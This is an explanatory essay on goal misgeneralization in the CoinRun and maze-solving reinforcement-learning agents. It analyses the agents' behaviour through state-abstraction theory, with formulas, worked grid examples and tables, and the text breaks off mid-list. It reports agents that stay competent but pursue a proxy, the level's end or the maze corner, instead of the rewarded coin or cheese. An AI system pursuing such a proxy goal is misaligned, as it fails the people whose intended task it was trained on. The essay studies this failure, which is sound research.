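# Do the CoinRun and maze agents confuse the goal with its usual place? Goal misgeneralization read as a failure of state abstraction

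## The two experiments and how the agents behaved

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Two of the earliest demonstrations used small video-game agents. One agent learned to run and jump through levels that always had a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The other agent learned to find cheese in the top-right part of a maze, and often headed for that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

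Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported both experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A year earlier, jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) had posted the results on the forum LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, using an older name for goal misgeneralization, "objective robustness failure".

### How the agents learned

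Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward. At each step, the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the situation, including where the agent is and where the coin or cheese is. The agent receives an observation of that state and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes given an observation. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. An episode is one play of one level.

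Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds into its basic model the distinction between a state and the observation of it, which can differ. In both games, the networks received a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. In the maze, the image shows the whole board, so the position of the cheese is always visible. In the coin game, it shows only the stretch of level around the agent, and the coin comes into view as the agent gets near. Langosco and colleagues gave their networks no memory of earlier images, so whatever a network registered about the coin at a given moment had to come from the current image.

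Training pushes up the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counted slightly less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999. The only reward in either game is 10 points for reaching the object, so a reward 100 steps away counts as 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05 points. The value of a state is the expected return from it under the agent's policy. With only this reward available, the value depends mostly on how likely the agent is to get the object, and slightly on how long it will take.

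The trained network has two outputs that share one stack of image-processing layers. The actor outputs the policy, which gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the value of the current state. Only the actor selects actions, while the critic helps train it. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the policy can therefore in principle choose actions that the critic rates as poor. The two outputs can fail in different ways, so a finding about the critic may not hold for the actor.

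The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between playing and adjusting the policy. The current policy plays in many parallel copies of the game. The algorithm then goes over the collected steps several times and estimates an advantage for each step, which is how much better things went after that action than the critic had predicted. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

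To keep one batch of experience from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a band around 1. Langosco and colleagues used a band from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action with a probability of 0.50 turned out well, there is therefore no incentive to raise its probability past 0.60 in that round. The same updates train the critic to predict returns more accurately. The procedure uses only images, actions and rewards, with no reference to coins or cheese, and only the rewards reflect what the designers wanted.

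The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents learn skills or just memorize levels. Procgen's levels are procedurally generated, which means that a program can create any number of them by making random choices within fixed rules. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Those levels varied widely in their walls, platforms and hazards, so memorization of levels is a poor explanation for how the agents later behaved.

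### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun the player starts at the far left of a side-scrolling level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and deadly chasms to reach a coin at the far right, next to the wall that closes off the level. Touching the coin gives 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else in the game gives points. Cobbe and colleagues released the game in this form. Langosco and colleagues changed only the test, where they put the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent did no further learning during the test, so it could not learn from the missing rewards.

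The agent still got through the levels, jumping gaps and dodging enemies as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end, where there was now nothing to collect. When it missed the coin, the episode eventually timed out with zero reward. Sometimes the agent ran or jumped into the coin along the way. To judge how many of these pick-ups were accidental, the researchers compared it with an agent that could not see the coin.

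The intended reward is the one used in training, here 10 points for touching the coin. A proxy reward is a different reward that agrees with it in training, such as one for reaching the end of the level. An agent that earned one on the training levels also earned the other, so a perfect training score is equally good evidence that it learned to pursue either. The two rewards differ on the test levels, where the agent's behaviour fits the proxy.

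The agent's proxy is harder to identify than it looks. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to "move right", but they acknowledge that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would look much the same on these levels, and they ran a further test with a wall that the agent could pass through. For now, "reaching the end of the level" is a good enough label for the proxy.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to PPO or the first network's lack of memory. Both teams found that varying the coin's place during training largely fixed the problem.

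### Why this is not plain incompetence

Agents often do badly in unfamiliar conditions because they stop acting competently. Shah and colleagues give an example from a 3D game in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This behaviour gives no reason to think the agent had acquired a strange goal. The CoinRun agent also scores badly, but it still crosses a whole level full of hazards.

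Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets little of the intended reward in an environment that differs from its training environment, because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The more familiar problem is a badly written reward, which an agent can score well on by doing something its designers dislike. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward but scored poorly on it.

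Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if it came from something pursuing a reward with how probable it would be under an arbitrary rule for turning observations into actions. They ran the test only in a toy 20-by-20 grid. There, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a policy that knew one memorized route and otherwise moved at random had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun and the maze, the judgment that the agents pursue a goal is based on watching what they do and finding a proxy reward that fits.

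*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies an easier check to similar agents. It also scores each trained policy under the proxy reward, which is not used in training, and on levels where the two rewards agree. A policy that does well on both of these but badly on the intended reward has kept its skills and is using them to pursue the wrong goal. An incompetent policy would do badly on all three measures.

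Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take "capable" to mean that a little further tuning would get the system to do the task well. If it were not capable, they would call the failure one of capability. They also state that a system can meet their definition without any internal representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues likewise define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. We can therefore call a failure goal misgeneralization without knowing what happened inside the network to produce it.

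### The cheese in the corner, and the cheese near the corner

The maze game puts a mouse and one piece of cheese in a maze, which ranges in size from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode.

In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues changed the training game instead of the test game, the reverse of what they had done with CoinRun. The ordinary maze game puts the cheese at a random spot, so they trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner and tested it on the ordinary game. In the test, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. People usually retell this version of the experiment, and its result is as clear as the CoinRun result.

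Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed less strictly in the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of 15 such networks, numbered from n = 1 to n = 15. Network n was trained in mazes where the cheese lay on a random free square among the top-right n by n squares, so n = 1 is the fixed-corner case. The larger the region, the more often the trained agent goes for the cheese at test. The paper mainly studies the n = 5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, the kind of layer that scans an image for local patterns. Its findings about that network's internals are therefore evidence about an agent trained with cheese near the corner, and they apply to the fixed-corner agent only by analogy.

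Both training setups put the cheese in the top right, but doing well required different behaviour in each. In the fixed-corner mazes, reaching the corner always meant reaching the cheese, so a network that ignored the cheese could have earned full reward. In the 5 by 5 version, going to the corner only got the mouse near the cheese, which could be on any free square in that region.

The mouse also could not have searched the region methodically without looking for the cheese. A network without memory gives the same action probabilities whenever it gets the same picture. If it ignored the cheese, it would have the same action probabilities going into a dead end as coming out, so it would wander at random. The n = 5 network could therefore earn more reward in training by registering where the cheese was, at least within that region. The smallest mazes fit entirely inside a 5 by 5 region, so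 in those the cheese could be anywhere on the board.

At test, the n = 5 agent goes to the cheese in some mazes, ignores it and goes to the top right in others, and in a few ends up at neither. To measure how often it reaches the cheese when the two goals conflict, Mini and colleagues used mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner divide. They started with 10,000 random mazes and removed those without a decision square, because the cheese in those mazes lies on or nearly on the way to the corner. They also removed those where the cheese was already inside the 5 by 5 region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

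The n = 5 network fails often enough to count as a case of goal misgeneralization, but it goes to the cheese more often than not. The usual summary, in which the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, doesn't fit this behavior. These mazes were selected so that the cheese is off the route to the corner, so an agent that ignored it should seldom reach it. Any account of the network's failures also has to explain why it usually goes to the cheese.

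### Two readings of the same behaviour

When the CoinRun agent is a few steps short of the end wall, it keeps going to the end whether the coin is just ahead, as it always was in training, or halfway back along the level, where the agent ran past it.

One explanation is that the network does not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. The two always happened together in training, so the network may have learned a representation that treats them as the same. On this reading, the agent does not choose the end of the level over the coin, because its representation does not separate them. The other explanation is that the network does represent where the coin is, but the policy heads right regardless. The same two explanations could apply to the mouse that turns towards the corner at a decision square, although its frequent successes already suggest that its network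 represents the position of the cheese to some extent.

Which explanation is right may even affect what to call the failure. If a network's layers discard the coin's position, a little tuning might not be enough to make the agent fetch the coin, and under Shah and colleagues' extra condition the failure would look more like a lack of capability. If the layers keep the position but the policy doesn't use it, the repair could be small. Watching the agents play won't show whether they failed to tell two kinds of state apart or told them apart and still acted wrongly, because running past a coin looks the same either way.

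## State abstractions and when merging states is safe

If a network does not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, it groups two kinds of state together. Reinforcement learning has a theory of such groupings, called state abstraction, which covers what an agent can ignore without losing reward.

### Markov decision processes and state abstractions

The theory models an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, builds one from six parts:

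- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that this action leads to state s′
- the discount factor γ
- a probability distribution over starting states

"Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

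Most of the results use two quantities. V\*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent plays as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then plays as well as possible:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′), summed over all next states s′

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions a

An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q\*.

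A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to a group. It merges two states s₁ and s₂ when φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). An agent that uses φ receives only the group, so anything it computes from the group, such as its action probabilities or an estimate of future reward, is the same in s₁ and s₂.

### What merging gains and what it can cost

Abel gives the example of an agent that must walk down a wide hallway to an exit that spans the far end. Its distance from the exit matters, but its sideways position doesn't. If the hallway is 10 squares wide and 50 long, there are 500 states, and merging each row leaves 50 groups. Once the agent learns to walk forward from one square, it will do the same from the other nine squares in that row, even if it has never stood on them.

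Merging states helps most when data is scarce. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trade-off between error from limited data and error from an inaccurate description of the environment. A coarser grouping gives the agent more experience of each group but blurs real differences between states.

Some merging is probably unavoidable in a game like CoinRun. The layout of the level is part of the state, so the agent has never seen any of the states in a new level. An agent that crosses the level competently must in effect treat many of those states like ones it saw in training.

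Merging states lowers the reward an agent can get when the states need different actions. Suppose that going left earns 10 points in s₁ and 0 in s₂, and going right does the reverse. An agent that can tell the states apart can always get 10. If φ merges them and both are equally likely, the agent averages 5 points whatever it does.

Abel calls this gap the value loss of the abstraction. It compares the best possible policy with the best policy that uses only the groups, in whichever state the gap is largest:

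value loss = min over group policies π of max over states s of [V\*(s) − V^π(s)]

V^π(s) is the value of state s under policy π. In the left-or-right example, the best group policy picks each direction half the time, and the value loss is 5.

### Four tests for merging

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the known kinds of state abstraction by what merged states must have in common. Four of its classes appear below, from the finest, which merges the least, to the coarsest. A grouping that meets the requirement for one class also meets the requirements for all the later ones. The examples use two actions, a and b, which end the episode unless stated otherwise.

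The strictest test requires merged states to agree on reward and transitions. Every action must pay the same in both states and must have the same probability of leading into each group C:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summed over the states s′ in C

A grouping that meets this condition is a bisimulation. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), the name reflects the idea that each process can simulate the other. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the everyday example of a grouping that records where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper. This grouping can safely merge two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper.

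The second test requires merged states to agree on the value of every action:

Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a

Suppose action a gives a reward of 9 in s₁. In s₂ it gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the agent can collect a reward of 10 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, that later reward is worth 9 when the agent takes a, so a has the same value in both states. If action b earns nothing in either state, s₁ and s₂ pass this test, but they aren't bisimilar because the immediate rewards for a differ.

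Li and colleagues define another class between these two, which requires action values to agree under every policy, not just optimal ones. If the agent can turn down the 10 points, this pair fails that test too, because under a policy that turns them down, a is worth 0 in s₂ but still 9 in s₁.

The third test requires agreement only on the best action and its value:

argmax Q\*(s₁, a) = argmax Q\*(s₂, a), and V\*(s₁) = V\*(s₂)

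Here argmax means the action with the highest value. Suppose action a earns 10 points in both states, while action b earns 5 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. The two states pass the argmax test because a is the best action in both. They fail the second test because the value of b differs between them.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, built a small grid world in which one action changes a colour setting, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Grouping states by the value of every action required keeping track of the colour, but grouping them by the best action and its value required only the agent's position.

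The loosest test requires agreement on the best action alone:

π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂), where π\* is an optimal policy

If action a gives 10 points in s₁ and 2 in s₂, and b gives none in either, the two states pass this test but fail the third. A taxi problem in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) provides a more natural example. Until the taxi has picked up its passenger, the best move doesn't depend on where the passenger wants to go. The destination can still affect how long the whole trip takes, and therefore the value of the state.

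The left-or-right pair fails all four tests. For groupings that pass, Walsh and colleagues list the consequences for two ways of finding a policy. Planning computes the best policy for the merged problem from a known model, and Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each group from experience.

| Merged states agree on | Does planning with the groups give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning with the groups give an optimal policy? |
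|---|---|---|
| Reward and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the learned values may never settle |
| Best action alone | Not always | Not always |

The grouping in the last row can make an optimal policy hard to find, even though the agent can still carry one out. Abel lists this kind of grouping as having zero value loss because all the states in a group share a best action.

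Jong and Stone show how this goes wrong in a two-step episode. On the first step, action a gives no reward and leads to a rich state, while b gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state. On the second step, either action gives a reward of 3 in the rich state, while in the poor state a gives none and b gives 1. Taking a and then b gives the highest possible total reward, 3.

The loosest test allows an agent to merge the rich state and the poor one because b is a best action in both. Once they are merged, both first moves seem to lead to the same place, and b earns 1 more point on the way. The agent therefore learns to start with b and gets 2 points instead of 3.

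Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search directly for a policy may still work with such a grouping. This matters for the CoinRun and maze agents because PPO adjusts the actor directly. An actor can merge states that share a best action and still act as well, but an accurate critic has to separate any of those states that differ in value. The layers they share can therefore discard only information that neither output needs, so some of what remains may be there only for the critic.

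### Merging states that are only similar

Exact agreement is rare in complicated environments, so Abel also studied groupings that merge states whose action values are close. Suppose that merged states never differ by more than ε in the value of any action:

|Q\*(s₁, a) − Q\*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε

Let π be the policy that is best in the merged problem. Its loss in the real one is then limited in every state:

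V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Abel's formal statement also multiplies this by the largest possible reward, but the proof gives the bound without that factor.

The proof has three steps. First, merging adds an error of at most ε to each action's value at each step, and these errors add up over future steps to at most ε / (1 − γ). Second, the action that looks best in the merged problem may be overrated by that amount and the truly best action underrated by the same amount, so a single choice loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) in value. Third, the agent makes such a choice at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1 / (1 − γ) and gives a total loss of at most 2ε / (1 − γ)².

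The bound weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. It is 200ε at γ = 0.9 and 2,000,000ε at γ = 0.999, the discount factor used for the CoinRun and maze agents. Those agents can earn at most 10 points per episode, so the bound is informative only if merged states differ by less than 0.000005 points. The actual loss could be far smaller, since this is a worst case, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for games like these.

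Abel proves a similar bound for states with nearly equal rewards and transitions. This bound grows with the number of groups because small errors in the transition probabilities add up across groups.

Closeness also doesn't carry over from pair to pair. With ε = 1, a state worth 0 is close to one worth 0.8, which is close to one worth 1.6, but the first and last are not close to each other. Abel avoids this by dividing the range of values into buckets of width d and merging two states only if each action's values in them fall in the same bucket. The bound still holds with d in place of ε, but there can be up to 2ⁿ times as many groups, where n is the number of actions.

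In Abel's experiments, the loss depended heavily on the kind of task. In randomly generated MDPs, performance fell smoothly as ε grew and the groups became coarser. In a taxi problem, the agent lost nothing until ε reached about 0.025, and then its performance collapsed. Abel attributes the collapse to the task having a goal. Once the grouping discards a fact the agent needs to reach it, the agent can't earn any reward. CoinRun and the maze game also pay only for reaching a goal, so small errors in grouping could be harmless there, while one particular merge could be disastrous.

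### Learning with a grouping that loses little value

A small value loss means that a good policy exists on the groups. Abel uses an environment with three states in a row to prove that an agent can still fail to learn one. The agent starts in the left-hand state and can move left, move right or stay. Staying in the right-hand state gives the maximum reward, and staying in either of the others gives 0.001. The left and middle states have similar action values, so a grouping with ε = 0.1 can merge them. Moving right is best in both, so an optimal policy still exists after the merge.

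The learner in Abel's proof is R-Max, an algorithm that assumes the maximum reward for any action it hasn't tried often enough. When several actions look equally good, it takes them in the fixed order left, right, stay. From the left-hand state, it bumps into the end, moves to the middle and stays there for a step. Then it moves back to the left and repeats the cycle.

The agent never reaches the right-hand state. It has tried moving right only from the left-hand state, but it applies the result to the whole group and concludes that moving right never leads out of the group. R-Max therefore keeps earning 0.001 points per step indefinitely. Without the grouping, it would have explored further and found the large reward.

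An agent learns an average over the states in a group, weighted by how often it tries each action in each state. A planner can fix those weights in advance, but a learner's weights depend on its behaviour and shift whenever its policy changes. Abel proves that learning in the merged problem can therefore proceed differently from learning in the real one through φ, even with the same algorithm and grouping.

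Changing the algorithm can sometimes fix this. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) studied a corridor in which the agent should always go right. They merged states that share this best action but differ widely in value. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress, even in very short corridors.

Eberhard and colleagues' modified version picks an action when it enters a group of merged states and keeps taking it until it reaches a different group. It quickly learned the optimal policy. Earlier guarantees had required merged states to have equal action values, but they proved that a weaker condition is enough for their method. The best policy must not depend on which of a group's usual entry states the agent enters through.

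### Safety depends on the reward

All four tests involve the reward, either directly or through Q\*, so a grouping can be safe for one reward and harmful for another. In the hallway example, merging each row into one group passes even the strictest test if the agent has to reach the exit. But if the only reward is 10 points for a coin in the middle of row 20, the agent has to go left or right depending on which side of the coin it is on, so the same grouping fails every test.

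Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state s. An agent that receives only the group φ(s) can represent R without error only if the reward is constant within each group. This is because there must be a function g such that R(s) = g(φ(s)) for every state. If φ merges s₁ and s₂, then g gives both the same number, so R(s₁) must equal R(s₂).

When this condition fails, Abel's merged MDP uses a weighted average of the rewards in each group. In the hallway, row 20 has one square worth 10 points and nine worth nothing. With equal weights, the merged problem gives a reward of 1 point for being anywhere in the row. An agent that planned for this reward would pursue a different goal, even though the merged reward was computed from the correct one.

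Merging states with different rewards can still preserve the behaviour. If the coin were against the left wall of row 20, the reward would still vary within the row, but an agent could get the coin from any square by walking to row 20 and then going left, which requires knowing only its row. Conversely, merging states can be unsafe even when the reward is constant within each group, because states with the same immediate reward may lead to different places.

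The same issue arises when an agent has to handle many tasks with different rewards. Abel considers a grouping that merges two states if they pass the chosen test in nearly all of a sample of tasks, where δ sets how many exceptions are allowed. In the worst case, the expected loss is the ordinary bound weighted by 1 − 3δ, plus the loss of all achievable value weighted by 3δ. The second term comes from tasks where the merge is wrong. If those tasks are rare, the average loss can be low even though the agent fails at them completely.

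Walsh and colleagues are more cautious and keep any feature that matters in at least one of the tasks they sample. They still warn that these features may not be enough if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

### Safety depends on which states count

The tests apply to pairs of states, so the result depends on which states we include. Training states are those an agent can meet in training, not all the states the environment allows. A grouping can pass every test on the training states and still be unsafe.

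Suppose a robot has to collect dirty dishes from the left or right side of a kitchen. In every training kitchen, the wallpaper is green if the dishes are on the left and blue if they are on the right. Grouping the training states by wallpaper color therefore produces the same groups as grouping them by dish position. But grouping by wallpaper would also merge a green kitchen that has dishes on the right with kitchens where the robot should go left. The training data can't expose this mistake because it contains no green kitchens with dishes on the right.

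Abel's three-state example suggests that a robot with the wallpaper grouping would go left, because everything it has learned about the "green" group comes from kitchens with dishes on the left. It would also act confidently, because the merged group is familiar.

Guarantees for learned groupings have the same limit. In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020) trained a neural network to group states that call for similar actions. They bound the difference between the resulting policy and the original one on the training states, then extend the bound to new states by adding terms for how easily the network could fit random noise and for the limited number of samples. The extended bound covers only new states drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

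A learned grouping of states can still work in cases the theory doesn't cover. Asadi and colleagues trained a grouping on tasks with the goal in three of four possible corners, then used it to learn the task with the goal in the fourth. But the goal's position varied across the training tasks, so the grouping had to be useful for more than one goal.

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, separates generalization within the training distribution from generalization outside it. In Lyle's example, many photo collections have the main subject in the centre of the frame, so a learning algorithm may learn to ignore the corners. The algorithm can do well on new photos from the same collection and still fail on photos with the subject in a corner.

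An agent's policy narrows the set of states further, because it determines which states the agent visits. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes groupings that give more weight to states a particular policy visits often. In one case, such a grouping could validly merge an entire task into a single state, but only because of the policy that set the weights.

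*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that full bisimulation can be too strict, because it accounts for policies the agent may never use, while a version tied to one policy can be too weak, because it may stop being valid when the policy changes.

The paper also notes that bisimulation methods can struggle when rewards are sparse, as they are in CoinRun and the maze. If an agent has not yet received any reward, merging every state passes even the strictest test on the agent's experience so far.

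More training data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Even a million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the far end would contain no state in which the agent reached the end and the coin was somewhere else.

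## What it would mean for these agents to merge the goal with the proxy

To apply this theory to the coin and cheese agents, we have to specify which states they would have merged. Langosco and colleagues do not describe their agents in terms of state abstraction, and more than one answer is consistent with how the agents were trained. A grid of nine squares is small enough to compare the answers exactly.

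### A mouse on a 3 by 3 grid

Suppose a mouse can move up, down, left or right on an open 3 by 3 grid. It starts in the bottom left, and a piece of cheese lies on one of the other eight squares. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. During training, the cheese is always in the top right.

A state is the mouse's position and the cheese's position, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 states. Langosco and colleagues described states the same way in the 20-by-20 grid where they tested whether a policy was pursuing a goal. The agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also received the positions separately, as three grids of yes-or-no values, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese.

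An agent that ignored the cheese grid would be using a place-only grouping, which records where the mouse is and nothing about the cheese:

φ(mouse position, cheese position) = mouse position

This grouping has nine groups, one for each square, with eight states in each. In training the cheese never moves, so the mouse can encounter only nine of the 72 states, one in each group. The grouping therefore merges no two training states, so on those nine states it loses no information and passes even the strictest test for safe merging.

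The errors all concern the other 63 states. The grouping puts each of these states with the training state in which the mouse stands on the same square. For example, if the mouse is in the centre and the cheese is in the bottom right, the mouse does whatever it learned to do in the centre when the cheese was in the top right.

Suppose the mouse has learned to go up, up, right, right. This route crosses the left-middle, top-left and top-middle squares and ends in the top right. If we place the cheese at random, the mouse finds it in 4 of 8 cases, while a mouse that pursued the intended goal would find it in all 8. The result is the same for all six shortest routes to the top right, because each covers four squares after the start.

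A mouse using the place-only grouping can still find the cheese in all eight cases. The route up, up, right, down, down, right, up, up visits every square once, so the mouse can follow it knowing only its own position. In training, this route would also earn the full 10 points, but after eight moves instead of four. Any discounting of later rewards therefore favours the shorter route when the cheese is in the top right during training, even though that route fails later. In a maze with dead ends, no route can visit every square just once.

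### How the proxy reward comes out of the grouping

The top-right group contains eight states. The cheese is in the top right in only one of them, so the intended reward is 10 in that state and 0 in the other seven. The proxy reward, 10 points for reaching the top right, is the same in all eight. An agent that receives only the group can therefore represent the proxy reward exactly, but not the intended reward.

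Abel's merged problem replaces the rewards in a group with their weighted average. If all 72 states had equal weight, every group except the bottom left, which never contains the cheese, would be worth 10 / 8 = 1.25 points, so the mouse would have no reason to prefer the top right.

In each group, training puts all the weight on the one state the mouse has encountered. Averaging the correct reward over each group with these weights gives 10 points for the top right and 0 for every other square. This is the proxy reward, so it can arise without anyone specifying it.

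*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a real case in which the grouping can be inspected. Its method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree as the policy. The tree applies a series of tests to the observation until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. All states that reach the same leaf get the same action, so the leaves are a state abstraction. In training, the goal was always in the top right and some lava was always in the same place. The tree solved this environment consistently, but inspecting it showed that it had not learned to reach the goal in general. A later tree solved versions in which the positions of the goal and the lava varied.

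We can't read off a neural network's groups like this, but we can repeat the eight-case test on a larger scale. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* ran trained policies on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was, and mapped how well each policy did for each cheese position. Some policies did badly for individual positions even though they coped with others. A trained network's groups may therefore be patchier than the ones in the 3 by 3 example.

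### Three groupings that fit the same training

In training, the mouse reaches the cheese and the top right at the same moment. It has one example of success and eight states in which it has not yet succeeded, and it could extend this experience to new states in several ways:

- **Place-only:** the mouse succeeds whenever it is in the top right, wherever the cheese is. This covers 8 of the 72 states.
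- **Either-or:** the mouse succeeds if it is on the cheese or in the top right. This covers 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 states. The grouping merges these 15 and keeps the other 57 separate.
- **Both-together:** the mouse succeeds only if it is on the cheese and the cheese is in the top right. This covers a single state. The grouping records the mouse's position and whether the cheese is in the top right, which gives 9 groups of one state and 9 groups of seven.

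The intended goal covers the 8 states in which the mouse is on the cheese. All four rules give the same answer for every training state, so training can't distinguish them.

To predict behaviour from a grouping, we need to assume how the mouse chooses its moves. We assume it takes a shortest route to the nearest state that counts as success, and stops there. A trained network might not plan this way, but using the same assumption for all three groupings lets us compare them.

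Under the either-or grouping, a mouse that starts in the bottom left goes to the cheese in all 8 cases, because the top right is four moves away and every other square is closer. Nobody watching the mouse from this start could tell that it had learned the wrong goal.

Now suppose the mouse starts in the top middle, one move from the top right, and the cheese is in the bottom right, three moves away. The either-or mouse steps into the top right and stops. Of the seven possible positions for the cheese, not counting the mouse's own square, the mouse fails in four and succeeds in one, the top right. In the other two, the cheese and the top right are equally close, and the assumption doesn't determine which one the mouse picks.

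The grouping that counts a state as success only when the mouse has reached the cheese and is in the top right corner makes a vaguer prediction. When the cheese is elsewhere, no state the mouse can reach counts as success, so it has nothing to aim for. It might wander, stand still or repeat an old habit.

| Rule for success | Cheese found from the bottom left | Start in the top middle, cheese in the bottom right |
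|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 8 of 8 | Goes to the cheese |
| Place-only | 4 of 8 | Goes to the top right |
| Either-or | 8 of 8 | Goes to the top right |
| Both-together | Sure only when it is in the top right | No preferred direction |

### Comparing the predictions with the agents

The CoinRun agent starts at the far left, so a moved coin is closer than the end of the level. An either-or agent would take any coin it could see and reach. The actual agent generally runs past the coin, which fits the place-only grouping much better.

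This account doesn't fit the evidence perfectly. An agent that tracks only the place should miss the coin as often as an agent that can't see it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed it somewhat less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin seems to have some influence on its behavior.

Langosco and colleagues also suggest that an agent trained with a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" in another position, which is close to the both-together grouping. This could explain why the agent doesn't go to the coin, but not why it goes so reliably to the end of the level. It would do that only if the end attracted it even when the coin is missing.

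By contrast, the maze agent trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 region usually reached the cheese even when the corner lay in a different direction, which a place-only agent would seldom do. An either-or agent could do this if the cheese was usually closer than the corner. Such an agent should fail more often as the cheese gets farther away and the corner gets closer, whereas an agent with the intended goal should go to the cheese at any distance.

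Experiments with two-feature objects offer some indirect evidence about which kind of rule networks tend to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared only one feature with the training object, which they would have had no reason to do if their rule required both features together.

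Brown and Young could predict these choices fairly well by giving each feature a value and adding the values up. Under a sum, an object with one matching feature is worth part of what an object with both is worth. A strict either-or rule would give it the full value, and a strict both-together rule would give it none. When they added terms for particular pairs of features, the predictions got worse. But the model with pairs also left out how training on one feature can change the value of another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

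The features need not count equally. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so colour mattered more in that experiment. If an object and its usual place also contribute separate amounts of value, the CoinRun agent could have learned a large value for the place and a small one for the object. This is only an analogy, since colour and shape move with an object and its usual place does not.

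### Where in the network the merge could be

The place-only, either-or and both-together groupings describe which states an agent treats alike. They don't specify which part of the network does so. Let h(o) be the output of the layers that the actor and critic share when the network receives observation o. The actor then computes action probabilities f(h(o)), and the critic computes a value estimate v(h(o)). For two observations o₁ and o₂, a merge could occur in three places:

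- The shared layers lose the difference: h(o₁) = h(o₂).
- The critic gives both the same value: v(h(o₁)) = v(h(o₂)).
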